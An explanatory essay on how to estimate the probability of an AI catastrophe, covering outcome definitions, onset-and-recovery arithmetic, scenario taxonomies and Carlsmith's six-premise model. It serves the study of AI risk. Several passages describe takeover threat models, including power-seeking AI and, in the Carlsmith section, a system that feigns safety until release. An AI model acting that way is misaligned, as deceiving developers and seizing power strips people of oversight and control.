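# Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe: onset, recovery and combining scenarios

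## What is being estimated, and where the numbers came from

Researchers, forecasters and governments estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, an event of global scale such as the death of a tenth of humanity. Humanity may recover from such an event, so many estimates concern worse, permanent outcomes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, or the permanent loss of human influence over the future. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe or any of these permanent outcomes, so nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases.

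In September 2026 one such number reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from the AI developer OpenAI to its rival Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied the same night that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

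Within two days, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026) and the backing of several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed it (The Next Web, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that many people took Hubinger's reply for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning. Lichtenberg pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that a nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that a claim can gain momentum in public whether or not it is true.

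Hubinger's estimate is clearer than most because he specifies an outcome and a time horizon, the period within which the outcome must occur to count. It is still hard to compare with someone else's estimate without knowing which outcomes the other person has in mind, whether their figure allows for recovery, and which scenarios (described routes from AI to disaster) it includes.

Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Paul Christiano described different outcomes, though to most readers they seemed to be saying the same thing. Hubinger wrote of killing all humans. Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that night of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably asked what is similarly bad to extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction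 warning*, reported that Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Humanity could permanently lose control and still survive, so someone who agrees with Christiano completely might give Hubinger's outcome a much lower probability.

The choice of outcome also determines how the estimate can be used. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. He notes that lowering that risk by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. This follows because extinction would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive. The same reduction in the chance of permanent disempowerment might save no lives, however valuable it was for other reasons.

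An extinction estimate already accounts for the chance of recovery, since nobody recovers from extinction, but a listener cannot tell from the figure how likely the speaker thinks recovery is. Suppose one person thinks a global AI disaster has a 50% chance of starting and that humanity would die out in a fifth of such disasters. Another gives the disaster a 12.5% chance and thinks humanity would die out in four fifths of them. Both put the chance of extinction at 10%, although the first thinks a disaster is four times as likely as the second does.

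Hubinger did not spell out how humans would die, according to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about technology that improves itself, which suggests that he was thinking of AI slipping out of human control. But people who discuss these dangers usually also consider a second path, in which humans turn powerful AI into a weapon, as Scribner explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hubinger did not say in his post whether the 10% includes an engineered pandemic that someone planned with AI help.

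Suppose an analyst considers three scenarios over one time horizon. The example is invented, with figures chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The recovery probability is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome, given that the catastrophe has begun.

| Scenario (all figures invented) | Chance that the catastrophe begins | Recovery probability | Chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe |
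|---|---|---|---|
| A: loss of control of AI | 10% | 40% | – |
| B: catastrophic human misuse of AI | 8% | 95% | – |
| C: gradual permanent disempowerment | – | – | 3% |

### Probability without a track record

An insurer who gives a driver a 2% chance of a crash this year has watched many similar drivers. The 2% is a frequency, and the insurer can check it against next year's accident figures. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that Hubinger's 10% figure for extinction by AI has no such basis, because nobody has observed an event of this kind and no established field has a history of predicting one. That seems right, and if so, the 10% is not a measured rate.

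That leaves the other common meaning of probability, a degree of belief. This is how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 (certain it will not happen) to 1 (certain it will). Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 10% thinks it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball, without looking, from a bag of 10 red balls and 90 white ones.

A single event can hardly show that a 10% estimate was wrong, since 10% allows for both outcomes. Forecasters therefore keep score over many questions. About one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 10% should happen. This check doesn't work for human extinction, because it is a single event and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

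Still, a person's degrees of belief have to be consistent. Someone who gives 10% to extinction cannot give 8% to "extinction or permanent loss of control", because the second event includes the first. Anyone who accepts Marks's wider wording must therefore give it a probability at least as high as the one they give to extinction alone.

Degrees of belief should also change with evidence, and other people's opinions are a kind of evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, said in 2024 that he put the danger above 50% based on his own reasoning. His estimate was 10–20% after he took into account the views of people who were less worried. Both figures are honest degrees of belief, so a journalist can accurately quote either one alone.

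### Conditional probability and the multiplication rule

The chance of recovery makes sense only if we assume a catastrophe has begun. Mathematicians call this a conditional probability and write it P(X | Y), "the probability of X given Y". It measures how likely X is among the cases where Y happens.

Playing cards show how this works. Draw two cards from a shuffled pack without putting the first one back. The chance that the first is an ace is 4/52. Given that it was, three aces remain among 51 cards, so the chance that the second is an ace too is 3/51. The chance of drawing two aces is the product, 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221. This is the multiplication rule:

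P(Y and X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

School examples with coins multiply plain probabilities, such as ½ × ½ for two heads. That works because coin tosses are independent, so the result of the first doesn't affect the second. Taking one ace out of a pack of cards makes another less likely, but the multiplication rule still holds because its second factor is the probability of drawing another ace once the first is gone. Using 4/52 for both cards would wrongly give 1 in 169.

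### From onset to permanent outcome

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the rule to AI. Call the beginning of a specified catastrophe its onset. Every future that contains a permanent outcome either contains that catastrophe as well or does not. No future can do both, so the two chances add up:

P(permanent outcome) = P(onset) × (1 − recovery probability) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

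The first term applies the multiplication rule again. One minus the recovery probability is the chance of some permanent outcome, given that the catastrophe has begun.

For scenarios A and C of the invented example, imagine 1,000 futures, each as likely as any other. Loss of control begins in 100 of them. Humanity recovers in 40 of those 100, and the other 60 end in a permanent outcome. In another 30 of the 1,000, people lose their influence little by little and for good, without any catastrophe. That makes 90 futures out of 1,000:

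0.10 × (1 − 0.40) + 0.03 = 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, or 9%

The 3% is a share of all 1,000 futures. If the analyst had meant 3% of the 900 without a catastrophe, the second term would be 2.7%. The sum excludes scenario B because A and B could both happen in the same future, so simply adding B's share would count some futures twice.

The calculation doesn't assume that onset and recovery are independent, and they very likely are not. Perhaps AI tends to escape control where governments are weak, and weak governments are also bad at recovering. The analyst's estimate for recovery should reflect such a link, but the formula stays the same because the 40% applies only to the 100 futures in which control has already failed, including any with weak governments.

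A recovery probability taken from past wars and epidemics would be the wrong number to put into the formula, because those disasters did not involve an AI system that was still running and might resist repairs. Using it would be like using 4/52 for the second ace. Sienicki and Sienicki define recovery as avoiding all the permanent outcomes, so a future in which people survive but have no prospect of regaining influence belongs among the 60.

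The second term is easy to forget because the word "catastrophe" suggests that every bad ending starts with a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki include it because, they argue, people could permanently lose meaningful agency through gradual institutional change. Leaving it out assumes that its probability is zero, which would lower the total in the invented example from 9% to 6%.

Even with B set aside, the analyst could give several answers to a casual question about the odds of disaster without changing any beliefs. The chance that control fails is 10%. The chance that control fails and the outcome is permanent is 6%, and the chance of a permanent outcome by either route is 9%. The chance that A or C happens, with or without recovery, is 13%. For extinction alone, which was Hubinger's event, the table gives only an upper limit of 6%, because it does not separate extinction from the other ways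 A can end.

Natural hazard researchers use a related breakdown, which Benthall writes as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Onset corresponds roughly to hazard, and failure to recover to vulnerability. Exposure, the value of what people stand to lose, has no counterpart in the formula above, which gives a probability rather than an expected loss.

Sienicki and Sienicki call their equation an accounting identity, meaning that it is true whatever numbers go into it. It cannot supply those numbers, and they do not estimate any themselves. The equation is useful because it requires people to state which quantity they are talking about, which they have seldom done in public.

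### How "p(doom)" spread

In 2008, long before the public had heard of such estimates, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Their questions specified both a deadline, 2100, and a level of harm, from a million deaths up to extinction. The median estimate for extinction through superintelligent AI was 5%.

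The shorthand that later caught on, "P(doom)", or the probability of doom, is much looser. It probably goes back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. For years it was jargon, used half-jokingly. It came into wider use in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

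The problem this causes was clear within months. In the spring of 2023 Christiano published separate estimates of about 20% for an AI takeover and nearly 50% for the much broader possibility that humanity would somehow have irreversibly ruined its future within ten years of building powerful AI. On May 3 the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) applied that figure to a takeover with many or most humans dead. On the same day a headline in *The Independent* gave a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". Someone who read both could easily have concluded that Christiano had changed his mind that day.

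Estimates circulating in 2026 span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Scribner quotes 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist and sceptic, would say only that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include futures from which people recover. Gowers mentions a 30% chance of extinction within five years as a view that some circles don't consider extreme. Much of this spread must be real disagreement, since no choice of definition would reconcile Yampolskiy's estimate with LeCun's. But differences in the outcome and time horizon being estimated could explain a good part of the gap among the figures between 10% and 30%.

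Hinton's range shows how loosely people quote such figures. Lichtenberg gives 10–20% as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe, while *Does AI pose an existential risk?* in The Conversation gives it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. When Hinton repeated the range on CNN in August 2026, he added that anyone who offers such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling".

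## Defining the outcome and listing the scenarios

Even if Hinton is right that these probabilities are gut feelings, people can compare them and check them for consistency as long as they know which event each one describes. Anyone who gives an estimate has to decide how bad the event must be, when it must happen, what part AI must play in it, and what to assume about the world in the meantime.

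### How bad, how soon and because of what

Definitions of "catastrophe" vary widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Assuming organizations and governments took no new measures, the experts on average put the probability of such an outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

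Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage, and few people would call it a global catastrophe, so this estimate is less alarming than it sounds next to Hubinger's figure. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of around 800 million deaths, including one in 2022, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The threshold must explain a lot of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, because different people took part.

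Even a single threshold can cover very different events. Saeri and colleagues also counted a worldwide slide into permanent authoritarian rule as catastrophic, though they concede that this may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert thinking of financial losses was therefore estimating the probability of a different event from an expert thinking of dictatorship.

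*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines a catastrophe as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order, and it counts every existential risk as catastrophic. Under that definition, scenario C of the invented example, the gradual and permanent loss of human influence, is a catastrophe. An analyst can use this broad definition or a narrower one that lists C separately, but an analyst who adds C to an onset estimate based on the broad definition will count it twice.

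The time horizon matters just as much. If humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct in each decade it reaches, the chance over seven decades is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Converting Hubinger's estimate this way requires a reason to think the risk is steady. Someone who expects most of the danger in the few years after superhuman AI arrives might give almost the same figure for 20 years as for 70.

It also has to be clear what must happen before the deadline. In scenario A, control of AI might fail two years before the deadline and the last human might die five years after it, so the onset would fall within the period but the extinction would not. The problem is worse for the other permanent outcomes because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. A workable rule is to require the catastrophe to begin before the deadline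 and to count its permanent consequences whenever they come. The recovery probability then has to follow the same rule.

Deciding what counts as "caused by AI" is harder. One common test counts any disaster that wouldn't have happened without AI. A nuclear war that people start deliberately would count if developments in AI brought them into conflict. Christiano uses a narrower definition. He thinks AI could speed up technological change so much that something else kills us soon afterwards, but he wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI". The broader test will become less useful over time, because almost any disaster will count once AI is involved in most of what governments and companies do.

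### What an estimate assumes

Some estimates cover a period that begins when a particular kind of AI is built. Christiano's 2023 probability that most humans die covers the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast for 2050. As an invented example, someone might give a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of such AI being built, and a 50% chance that it is built before 2040. If the danger doesn't depend on the arrival date, arrivals before 2040 contribute 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 percentage points, to the chance that most humans die by 2050. AI that arrives in 2045 adds to that chance only if it kills most humans within five years.

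Other estimates are conditional on what governments and companies do. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about two futures, one in which existing practices continue and one in which organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% in the first future and 12% in the second. Each figure assumes that its future happens, so a forecast also depends on how likely each future is. Someone who accepted both figures and thought the two futures equally likely, with no others possible, would forecast about 17%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the second future short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

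Christiano put the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, taking into account people's efforts to prevent one. He said it would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort, though he doubted whether "no effort" was a coherent thing to imagine. A reader countered with 95% or more, but that was the probability of disaster given that whatever safeguards people try turn out to be inadequate. The two views are compatible, because assuming that the safeguards are inadequate already assumes most of what would lead to disaster.

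A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who had collected published estimates in a database, warned that most of them aren't directly comparable because of such differences. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's, for instance, covered only one type of scenario and only the years before 2070. No general conversion factor exists, so anyone who wants to compare two estimates has to find out what probability each person would give the same event.

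### The three permanent outcomes

Sienicki and Sienicki define human extinction literally, as the state in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions would not meet this definition, nor would one that left the survivors unable to have children, as long as any of them were still alive. Someone who would be content for non-human successors to carry on civilization may need a different definition, because the literal one counts that future as extinction.

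Irreversible collapse means people permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization. Recovery wouldn't have to bring back today's technology or institutions. Permanent disempowerment means people lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and have no realistic way to regain it.

In a trivial sense extinction brings about the other two, since the dead have neither a civilization nor any influence. Collapse and disempowerment are more useful as descriptions of survivors, and then none of the three outcomes implies another:

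- An engineered disease could kill everyone while the power stations were still standing and no AI was in charge. That is extinction alone.
- A war fought with AI weapons could destroy the AI systems as well and leave scattered villages that govern themselves but can never rebuild. That is collapse alone.
- People could live long, comfortable lives in a thriving economy run by AI systems that they can neither overrule nor replace. That is disempowerment alone.

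Collapse and disempowerment can also occur together, if the survivors of a collapse live under AI control. Adding the two probabilities would count that future twice.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish. A collapse that lasts three centuries may still be recoverable, and a small chance of recovery is not the same as none. In the invented example, 60 of the 100 futures in which control fails end in a permanent outcome. To defend that figure, an analyst needs to explain why any survivors could never rebuild or regain control, because evidence of terrible damage doesn't establish that the damage is permanent.

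### Christiano's breakdown

Christiano's 2023 estimates show how one person can assign several very different probabilities to different outcomes. He defined a takeover as AI systems governing the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people, and he thought people might well survive it.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
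| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% in other ways, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

The first two rows both include the 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people, so the chance of a takeover, mass death or both is 22% + 20% − 11%, or 31%. The remaining 15% brings the total to 46%. Adding the three headline figures as if they were separate dangers would give 88%, almost twice Christiano's estimate.

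"Most humans" meant more than half, so the 20% is not an estimate of the probability of extinction. Yet Christiano added the whole 9% for mass death without a takeover to his total for irreversible outcomes. This treats the probability of recovery as zero, even though billions of people might survive such a disaster. When a reader asked about the wording, he said he had been imprecise and had assumed that most humans dying this way was about as likely as extinction. If humanity could recover from some of these disasters, his total should be lower than 46%, by at most nine percentage points.

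Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people within the first ten years. Counting later deaths would raise that figure, but Christiano didn't estimate them.

He asked readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Whatever numbers he gives, he has to count a takeover that kills most people under both headings, but only once in the total.

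### Sorting the scenarios

After defining the outcome, we can list the ways it could happen. One method is to start with all the futures that meet the definition and repeatedly divide them into smaller groups. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does this for omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. It first divides the futures by whether anyone intended to kill, then divides the intentional cases by whether the killer was a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. An attacker who means to kill only some people but kills nearly everyone counts as intending to kill, much as in the law of murder.

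A story illustrates each of the five categories. In the unintentional case, robots gain legal rights and come to do most of the world's producing and consuming. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, and people without money or political power starve. In the state case, rival governments program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line, and each counterattack provokes a larger one. The other stories involve a robotics company that releases a pathogen after a government attacks a different robotics company, terrorists who rehearse in simulated worlds, and an AI that obtains a copy of a more general system and uses it to take over the internet.

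Any omnicide fits at least one category, and some fit two. For example, a terrorist group and its AI might both aim to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman avoid double counting by putting each scenario in the earliest category on their list that fits, and individuals come before AI. This makes the last category, "omnicide by AI", narrower than a casual reader would expect, because it covers only cases in which no human intended to kill.

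The list is complete only for omnicide. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, as well as bad futures in which people survive, so Scenario C of the invented example falls outside the list. Each category is also broader than the story that illustrates it. The chance that robots crowd out farming exactly as Critch and Tsimerman describe is much smaller than the chance of unintentional omnicide by any route.

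Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sorts scenarios by how the harm builds up. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic upheaval, gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, restricts existential catastrophe to "a single decisive event". An analyst who uses Ord's definition will leave accumulative scenarios off the list, however likely they are.

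Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative scenarios is separate from the one based on intent, since an intentional disaster can be slow and an accidental one sudden. For a decisive scenario, the analyst can estimate how likely the event is, but for an accumulative one, the analyst has to estimate how fragile society might become and then how likely a shock would be to bring it down. That shock may be fairly ordinary and have nothing to do with AI, so an analyst who looked only for terrible AI events, or judged each disruption on its own, would miss the scenario.

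Kasirzadeh explains how such a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate its probability. An accumulative risk differs from scenario C because it ends in a collapse, while in C everything may keep running smoothly without human control.

### Imagining disasters that have never happened

Categories help only if people can think of scenarios to put in them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry about what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. This tendency is especially misleading for AI, because the disasters that people fear most have no precedent. They divide possible disasters into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has thought of yet. They want people to imagine as many of the last group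 as possible before they happen.

Their template is an exercise from American terrorism insurance. A government questionnaire asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. No attack like it had ever happened, but the detail gave insurers a specific event to assess.

"Dark speculation" proposes doing this routinely. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and passes it to underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers. They estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much damage it would do. They also watch for real disasters and revise their estimates of those. The agency combines the results into an overall estimate, publishes it with the story, and then starts on a new story.

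The benefit can be put in figures. Let λ be how often an imagined disaster is likely to occur per year, ξ the average loss when it does, and π the share of this risk that an analyst would take into account without the exercise. On average, that analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A hypothetical disaster that happens once a century on average and costs $500 billion has an expected cost of $5 billion a year. If the analyst would otherwise have taken a fifth of that cost into account, the shortfall is 0.8 × 0.01 × $500 billion, or $4 billion a year.

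This assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average, and there is little to check them against. Insurers in the terrorism exercise mainly estimated losses, but underwriters in dark speculation also estimate probabilities, which are harder to judge for an event without precedent. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the procedure can make the final estimate worse. Carpenter and colleagues therefore keep the two groups separate. Writers can then pursue a horrifying idea without having to defend its likelihood, and underwriters can give it a probability close to zero.

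They also acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble familiar stories, and that publishing the results could help malicious people or show a misaligned AI which attacks humans are prepared for. Their paper is a proposal with a mathematical model, so it doesn't show how well underwriters would do with AI catastrophes in practice. The basic idea still seems to me a sound way to find scenarios, even for someone who doubts the resulting probabilities.

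### Where lists go wrong

The most obvious fault is that the entries overlap. Saeri and colleagues list dangerous AI capabilities separately from weapons and cyberattacks, with average catastrophe probabilities of 21.5% and 21%. They note that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so adding the two figures would count that disaster twice. The list has 18 risks of at least 10% each, which would add up to at least 180%, more than any probability can be. The researchers warn against inferring that some catastrophe is highly likely, since they never asked the experts how likely at least one catastrophe was.

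One way to test the list is to write down a dozen specific futures and have two people sort them separately. If they put the same disaster under different headings, the list needs clearer boundaries or a tie-breaking rule like Critch and Tsimerman's. Some entries may turn out to be causes of disasters rather than disasters themselves. "Competitive dynamics", another of the 24 risks, describes a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, and the resulting disaster could easily appear under another heading as well. Even if the boundaries are clear, more than one scenario could happen, so adding the probabilities still takes some care.

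Missing entries are harder to spot. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault trees* (1978), named after diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. They showed some mechanics a full diagram of why a car might not start and others a version with three major branches missing. Both groups had to divide 100 failures among the branches they saw, including one for "all other problems". The second group should have put all the failures from the missing branches there. But across the research, people were quite insensitive to what had been left out. An analyst who starts from someone else's list of AI scenarios is likely to make the same mistake.

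The way a list divides its scenarios can also affect the estimates. *Fault trees* found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two. Splitting scenario B into engineered pandemics and cyberattacks might therefore raise its total above 8% without any new evidence. To check for this, the analyst can estimate B both whole and in parts, count futures with both kinds of attack only once, and investigate any difference.

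The analyst can look for gaps by combining the classifications. For each of the three permanent outcomes, the analyst can ask how a state, an institution, an individual or an AI might cause it on purpose, how it might happen without anyone intending harm, and whether each of these could happen suddenly or gradually. That makes 3 × 5 × 2, or 30, combinations. Some will be far-fetched, but the analyst should be able to say why. In the invented example, it isn't clear which of the three headings, if any, would cover a war that automated drones escalated without anyone misusing them or losing control of AI as a whole. If none does, the analyst has unintentionally given that scenario a probability of zero.

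No search will find every scenario, so a complete list also needs a catch-all entry. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey that asked them to suppose AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five described scenarios and "other scenarios". The median for each described scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in print.

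Nobody can estimate the catch-all in the way they estimate the other scenarios, because without a description there are no steps to examine and no safeguards to assess. It can also be large enough to change the overall estimate substantially. One person who responded to Christiano's figures gave 31% to doom, 36% to things turning out fine, and 33% to futures that fitted neither category. Depending on how those futures turn out, the chance of doom could be anything from 31% to 64%.

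The best check is to see how fast the catch-all shrinks as people look for new scenarios. If each new round adds a scenario with a probability of a few per cent, a lot is probably still missing. If several different groups find only variations on scenarios already listed, the remainder may be small, although the groups could all share the same blind spot. The estimate should show whatever is left as a separate figure or range. The invented example has no catch-all, so its 9% is the chance of a permanent outcome through A or C, not the total risk from AI.

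## Estimating onset by breaking a scenario into steps

The invented example assumes a 10% chance that people lose control of AI. An analyst who had to defend that figure might split the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the results. Suppose, again with invented figures, there is an 80% chance that, within the time horizon, companies build AI capable of escaping control. If they do, there is a 50% chance that some of it tries to escape, and if it tries, a 25% chance that the attempt grows into a catastrophe. The product is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25, or 10%.

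This is a step model. People disagree about whether forecasters can estimate the probability of each step well and about what the product leaves out, but not about the arithmetic, which only applies the multiplication rule repeatedly.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known step model of AI risk. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that a system with badly chosen goals might try to take power from humans, because power is useful for almost any goal.

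| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
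| Damage: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Takeover: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. His steps cover a permanent outcome as well as onset, because the takeover premise is false if people regain control after the damage.

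The 80% for incentives allows for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do most of the work and nobody will need AI that plans. Carlsmith found the alignment premise especially hard to judge. A system could pretend to be safe until its release if being released served its goals, but developers will be looking for this and may catch it. However, a company might knowingly release a risky system because its rivals were doing the same.

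He expects smaller accidents to give some warning before AI does a trillion dollars of damage, but he is pessimistic about countries working together in response. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage on that scale falls far short of defeating humanity. He therefore gives the takeover premise a probability of no more than 40%.

Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because one could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

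The 5% figure alone leaves out most of his uncertainty. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high figures for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the individual premises, and many different changes could produce that rise. Either doubling the alignment premise from 40% to 80% or raising both the alignment and takeover premises from 40% to 57% would be enough. The second change would imply less pessimism about the technical problem than the first, and more about people's ability to respond.

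### What happens if the AI is certain to arrive

A change of mind about timing could hardly account for the whole revision. Setting the timing premise to 1 and leaving the rest alone gives

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079, or about 8%

Carlsmith's 2021 estimates already implied this figure. His remaining premises all assume that the AI becomes feasible by 2070, so 8% was his probability of catastrophe given that it does. But the figure averages over every arrival date up to 2070, and someone who is certain that the AI will arrive usually expects it early.

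An early date could change the probabilities of the other premises. When Carlsmith gave alignment 40%, he took into account that 50 years is a long time to make progress, and researchers would have much less time if the AI arrived in ten. An early arrival would also give the AI decades to do damage before the 2070 deadline, compared with one year if it arrived in 2069. However, AI that arrives soon will probably resemble existing systems, so researchers can learn more about its faults in advance.

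Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the 65% consists of a 25% chance that the AI arrives before 2040 and a 40% chance that it arrives between then and 2070. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 12% after an early arrival and 5.3% after a late one. The total is 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.40 × 0.053, or 5.1%, as in Carlsmith's model. Someone who becomes sure of an early arrival should raise their estimate to 12%, but the shortcut of changing the 65% to 1 would give only 8%.

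### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. He suspected that Silver had judged every stage as if the candidate were still as weak as he first seemed. A candidate who wins four contests that looked like coin tosses is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the estimate of his chances in the fifth should be higher. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this don't adjust enough, because an imagined surprise affects them less than a real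 one.

He describes two further errors. People forget that an event can happen without going through every listed stage. They also tend to choose middling probabilities because 95% sounds overconfident, and multiplying enough middling probabilities makes anything look unlikely.

Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give about 50% to each of n steps, the product will be about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between these, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

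Soares's figures show the effect on a small scale. For a three-premise version of the argument, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For all six premises, the quick estimates were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Splitting the argument more finely lowered the result by eight percentage points, even though Soares's beliefs were the same.

Carlsmith foresaw part of this and included the three-premise version in his paper. It keeps timing at 65%, gives 35% to alignment and 20% to everything after it, and comes to 4.6%. Halving the number of steps barely changed his answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

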